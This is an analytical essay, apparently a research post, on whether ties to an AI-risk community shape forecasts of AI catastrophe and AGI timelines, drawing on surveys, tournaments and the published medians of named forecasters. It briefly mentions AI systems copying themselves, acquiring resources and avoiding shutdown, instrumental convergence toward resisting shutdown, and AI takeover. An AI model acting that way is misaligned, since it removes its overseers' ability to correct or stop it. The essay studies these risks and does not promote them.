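Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and look for a "crux", a question whose answer would change their minds. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

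| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
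| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The skeptics had little to do with even this small change. Three of the six cited the fact that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, and only one cited a better understanding of a base rate, how often other species died out after humans arose.

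The skeptics and the concerned group nevertheless understood each other fairly well. At the end, each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. Both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, and they gave similar odds of something going badly wrong within a thousand years. They disagreed about how fast events would move and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

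#### Would new evidence bring them together?

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the best 33 that would have an answer by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

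That sounds discouraging, but it partly follows from arithmetic. A forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, weighted by how likely each is. If someone at 0.1% thinks there is a probability $q$ of moving to 1% or more, then

$$q \times 1\% \leq 0.1\%$$

so $q$ can't exceed 10%. A skeptic who expected to be persuaded would already have a higher forecast.

The skeptics thought there was only about a 1% chance that METR would make this finding, but said that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. They were therefore willing to revise their forecast substantially because of a test by an organisation inside the network, though 80 hours of the network's arguments had hardly changed it.

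Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people might conform to their peers, or might assume that if someone whose reasoning they trust has changed position, there must be surprising new information. They consider the second explanation more likely. Participants on both sides expected to learn more from their own side changing its mind than from most events in the world, so social ties could matter a good deal even when argument with opponents does not.

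### Surveys of AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
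| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ from academics and industry staff on every row, and they were more inclined to think that current methods could produce AGI. Academics and industry staff hardly differ from each other. But the safety column probably represents only seven people, because every average in it matches a whole number divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, England, which also funded the survey. They may agree because of the programme, and their answers tell us little about safety researchers in Berkeley.

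Field's more useful evidence is about how well respondents knew the arguments. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The relationship looks stronger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

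Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

The survey included a small experiment on this point, in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people responded much the same way to Aschenbrenner's scenario as to the magazine article. However, a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, and 24 of the 111 respondents had dropped out by the final part of the survey.

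Timelines also differ widely among researchers outside the network. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74. Most of the network's offices are in North America, so the group with more contact with the network gave the later dates. Researchers can evidently arrive at early timelines without contact with forecasters in Berkeley.

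### Community, knowledge or recruitment?

At least three things could explain why people closer to the network worry more. They may have absorbed their community's views, may know the arguments better, or may have joined because they were already worried.

Greater knowledge looks like the weakest of these explanations, at least for the gap on catastrophe. The skeptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the case for concern and still ended with a forecast of 0.12%. They might lack understanding that takes years to develop, but nothing in the project suggests that another few hundred hours would have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

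The forecasts' accuracy gives the knowledge explanation a little more support. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, five years before the experts' median forecast and ten before the superforecasters'. The experts may therefore have known something useful about how fast AI was improving, though this doesn't show that they were right about extinction. In the AI Digest survey, too, people with early timelines were about as accurate as everyone else on short-run questions.

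A good forecasting record does not by itself lead to low estimates of risk. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford had all done unusually well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that this was a tiny sample and that community ties could explain the higher estimates. Superforecasters are also a community, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The comparison is therefore between two networks, and some of the gap could come from superforecasters' shared habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before.

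Recruitment of people who already held different views fits the results best. The groups were far apart when each study began, and their views hardly changed. In the 2023 project, the institute chose people for their opinions, and in the tournament it relied on volunteers and its own contacts. Personality may add to the effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which suggests that they were more conscientious, while early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If openness makes people more likely both to join an unusual movement and to take unusual risks seriously, membership and concern would be correlated without either causing the other.

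But a gap on the first day of a study could also result from earlier influence. Many of the concerned participants had probably spent years among people who worry about AI, and any change in their views during that time would have happened before anyone asked for a forecast. A study that starts with established adults can't distinguish someone who was already worried on joining the network from someone who became worried at 22 in a university club.

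### A panel that asks the same people again

The institute's newest project is better suited to this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), respondents to the second round, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. A single fellowship or referral dominated Field's sample of safety researchers, but this is unlikely to happen with 277 experts.

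The institute first asked the panel about AGI timelines in summer 2025 and asked again in the eighth round, published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeated forecasts show whose timelines changed and when, which a single survey can't. But profession is still a poor proxy for ties to the network, because an economist might work for Epoch AI and a think-tank researcher might never have met an AI forecaster. If the institute also asked panellists each year where they worked, which events they attended and whose forecasts they trusted, it could see whether their timelines changed before or after they joined the network.

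In the eighth round, panellists were also asked to forecast progress on METR's time horizons. Insiders and outsiders share this input, so they could agree without any contact.

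## Within the network, do closer ties go with closer forecasts?

Closer ties don't consistently go with closer forecasts, judging by those that a few well-known people have published. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, colleagues at the AI Futures Project, were about five years apart on when AI would match top human experts. By November they and their coauthors all expected a major milestone in 2027, but people outside their team moved in the same direction at the same time, after reading the same METR report.

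### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil spent three hours in a written conversation about why their timelines differed. All three estimated when AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023. Habryka, who hosted the conversation, gives their medians in *AI Timelines* as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

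All three have had roles at Epoch AI, but there is no sign that they had them at the same time. In 2023 Erdil worked at Epoch, Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, which funded Epoch, and Kokotajlo was at OpenAI. Cotra and Kokotajlo are not known to have had roles at Epoch until 2026, after Erdil had left. The tenfold range is therefore evidence about people who knew each other's arguments but were not colleagues.

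Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil also had a model in common. Kokotajlo said his starting point was Cotra's model, which he called the best available, especially with the extensions by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI. Erdil had been working on newer versions of Davidson's model. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think it had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he fully accepted this approach, his forecast would roughly match Cotra's.

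Erdil could give half the weight to Cotra's approach and still have a median three times as long as hers. Suppose, for illustration, that her forecast gave a 75% chance of AGI within 40 years. For Erdil's median to be 40 years, the other half of his view must have given only a 25% chance, since the average of 75% and 25% is 50%. He expected a very long wait if more computing power turned out not to be enough, because he saw no other clear path to AGI.

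Within the model, Kokotajlo thought AGI would need less computing power than Cotra did, by a few powers of ten. He also thought it would probably arrive while companies could still expand quickly by buying chips that were already available, whereas she thought it would more likely come later. She expected more delays from models being poor at learning from examples, and from the work of turning models into reliable products.

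Some of their earlier disagreements had already disappeared. Kokotajlo recalled that they used to disagree about how much AI would speed up AI research before AGI, until Cotra took Davidson's work on this into account. Davidson had been her colleague at Open Philanthropy, so their tie may have influenced her, although the argument could also have persuaded a stranger. But Cotra thought the main reason her timeline had changed was that she had started to think AGI would probably come from language models plus some tinkering.

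The table compares their 2023 medians with later ones. The later questions are similar but not identical, and Cotra gave only a rough date.

| Forecaster | Median in 2023 | Wait in 2023 | Median in 2025 or early 2026 | Wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 4 years | 2030 | 4 years |
| Cotra | 2036 | 13 years | Early 2030s | About 6 years |
| Erdil | 2063 | 40 years | 2045 | 19 years |

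Cotra's wait fell from about three times Kokotajlo's to one and a half times, because her forecast date became earlier and his later. Erdil's date moved by 18 years, more than anyone else's, but his wait was still about three times Cotra's.

Events could explain much of this even if the forecasters didn't influence each other. One person who reviewed *AI Timelines* later thought that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, and that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. If so, all three had reason to move in the directions they did.

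In an interview with 80,000 Hours, where she gave her later date, Cotra suggested why such disagreements last. People who expect slow change can explain away the other side's view because enthusiasts have often wrongly predicted that a new technology would transform economic growth. People who expect fast change think their opponents assume bottlenecks without showing that any particular one is serious enough to slow it. Each side therefore has a reason to discount the other's arguments, even if they meet often.

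### Agreement within the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's website plots individual members' probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, so readers can compare colleagues' forecasts.

The team's best-known scenario made its members' forecasts look closer together than they were. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. Because the forecasts have long tails, 2027 can be the most likely year even though most of the probability comes after it. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the other authors' ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lifland's was around 2031.

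Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts still differed in January 2026, despite their work together. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2035, while Kokotajlo's was 2030. Both had moved their medians later since the scenario came out, Lifland by more.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then both moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their medians for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In about three months, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were newer METR data on time horizons and the performance of new models.

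The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts shrank slightly in years but grew as a ratio. At the start of the year, Lifland expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo. By April, it was about 1.9 times as long, because both waits had become much shorter. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed some of their disagreement to differences in the model's settings. He guessed that the most important consideration outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to an Automated Coder.

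#### A case of deference between colleagues

In August the team published a third set of forecasts, by Brendan Halstead. He gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so his median was before 2030. With his settings, the model produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought this was too confident.

The same update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, contains a clear example of deference. In the team's simple model, the Automated Coder's date depends partly on how quickly uplift minus one doubles. One reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he respected the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

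Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That would happen in late 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or around May 2028 with a doubling time of 5 months. His colleagues' opinions therefore moved the simple model's date by up to six months, which is small compared with the two years between his and Lifland's medians that April.

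#### The METR report of November 2026

A single METR report then had a much larger effect. METR published it on 5 November after 11 weeks of research on Anthropic, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed.

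Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. All six authors now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

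The team still did not fully agree. They gave a range of 35% to 65% for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028, so some may have thought it likely and others unlikely.

People outside the team also changed their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new predictions by Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

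The report therefore looks like a shared input, but ties may still affect which evidence people find convincing. For example, Christiano oversaw the project that became METR, and someone who had never met its staff might trust its estimates less. Mowshowitz notes that many people remained skeptical.

### Does Epoch AI have its own outlook?

One LessWrong user has argued that Epoch AI "has its own scene", with ideas that differ from those of other groups concerned about AI. These include long timelines, slow takeoff (a gradual rise to very powerful AI), eventual explosive economic growth and optimism about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

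The user associated these ideas with four people: Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil and Jaime Sevilla. The first three have since left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize together. If the outlook was mainly theirs, it may now be much less common at Epoch AI, and it may never have been typical of the rest of the staff. The three starting a company together also fits selection, since people who already agreed would be likely to do that.

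Others in the discussion questioned parts of this description. One said the ideas were a different set of positions on questions that had mostly come from LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than new ideas. Another, apparently a member of the group, reported having moved to shorter timelines a few years earlier. A critic accused the group of dismissing short timelines instead of being curious about them, but based this on one conversation and accepted that it might not be typical.

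The AI Futures Project uses Epoch AI's data but does not share the late timelines associated with Epoch AI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses Epoch AI's figures for the revenue of leading AI companies, which is about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team treats this simple extrapolation as weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

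Lifland and Erdil likewise draw different conclusions from the same benchmark results. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between their timelines is how strongly they treat progress on benchmarks as evidence of progress towards AGI.

There is some sign that people on the same team make closer forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' medians were all between the late 2020s and early 2030s, while Erdil's was 2045. But Cotra's later forecast of the early 2030s was also within that range, though she had never been on their team. Erdil's median also doesn't show how closely Epoch AI's staff agreed with each other, because it is only one person's forecast.

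### A pair test with six forecasters

Enough forecasters have published medians to allow a small version of the pair test. The table lists six people who published medians in 2025 or early 2026 for roughly similar milestones. Cotra's "early 2030s" counts as 2032, and each wait is the median year minus 2026.

| Forecaster | Role in the six groups in early 2026 | What AI can do at the milestone | Median | Wait |
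|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project director; Epoch AI adviser | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 4 years |
| Cotra | METR staff; Epoch AI board member | Beat top experts at all remote tasks | Early 2030s | 6 years |
| Patel | None known | Learn any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | 6 years |
| Lifland | AI Futures Project staff | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2035 | 9 years |
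| Toby Ord | None known | Be capable of taking over the world, and double the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 12 years |
| Erdil | None known; formerly Epoch AI | Do all remote work | 2045 | 19 years |

Six people form 15 pairs. The next table starts with the closest tie and adds weaker ones row by row. The gap is again the difference between the natural logs of two waits. The last column shows how often the tied pairs' forecasts would be at least as close if the names were shuffled.

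| Ties counted | Tied pairs | Mean gap, tied | Mean gap, untied | Chance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same employer | Kokotajlo–Lifland | 0.81 | 0.68 | 11 in 15 (73%) |
| Also roles at the same group | Adds Kokotajlo–Cotra | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32 in 60 (53%) |
| Also comments on the same draft | Adds Cotra–Lifland | 0.54 | 0.72 | 8 in 20 (40%) |
| Also the 2023 dialogue | Adds Erdil–Cotra and Erdil–Kokotajlo | 0.87 | 0.59 | 77 in 90 (86%) |

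The third row includes Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

None of the results is close to significant at the usual 5% level. The only two colleagues gave dates further apart than the average untied pair did, while Cotra and Patel, who had no known role in the same group, gave about the same date. Counting the 2023 dialogue as a tie reverses the direction of the result, so the answer depends heavily on a judgement about what counts as a tie.

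The sample is very small and hand-picked, so it can't show that ties have no effect. With one tied pair out of 15, even perfect agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland could have happened by chance one time in 15. Only those two answered exactly the same question. Habryka invited Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil to the 2023 conversation because they disagreed. People with unusual views may also be more likely to publish their medians, or to attract attention when they do. The six may therefore disagree more than typical forecasters.

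The November forecasts allow a second test, with seven people and one milestone. All six people who signed the AI Futures Project's update thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was more likely than not, while Mowshowitz, the only outsider, thought it was slightly less likely than not. But if one of seven people disagrees, chance alone would make it the outsider one time in seven. The six opinions were also not fully separate, since the team signed the same post, and some of the six could have been only slightly above 50%.

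### Forecasters who changed group

Cotra is the clearest case of someone who moved from one of the six groups to another and then revised her forecasts. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the end of the year. According to an EA Forum summary, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development and a 5% chance of AI that beats top human experts. After joining METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative", citing METR's time horizons.

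Her new colleagues may have influenced her, but Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in the same direction over about the same months without changing employer. They cited the same public measurements, so she could have revised her forecast without joining METR. Her post was also about software engineering, and she could have changed that forecast without moving her AGI date as much.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a group with people whose timelines were mostly later than his. His median forecast then moved from 2027 to 2028, and by early 2026 it was 2030. This shift could reflect his new colleagues' influence, but Lifland's median also became later, and METR's finding that AI had helped experienced developers less than they thought gave both men a reason to expect slower progress. In 2026 Kokotajlo's forecasts became earlier again while he was still working with the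 same people, so their influence can't explain the whole pattern.

Erdil's median moved from 2063 to 2045 between 2023 and 2025, mostly or entirely while he worked at Epoch AI. This brought it closer to the earlier dates that Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, though it remained much later than either of theirs. A group with a strong preference for long timelines might have kept his median from moving this way.
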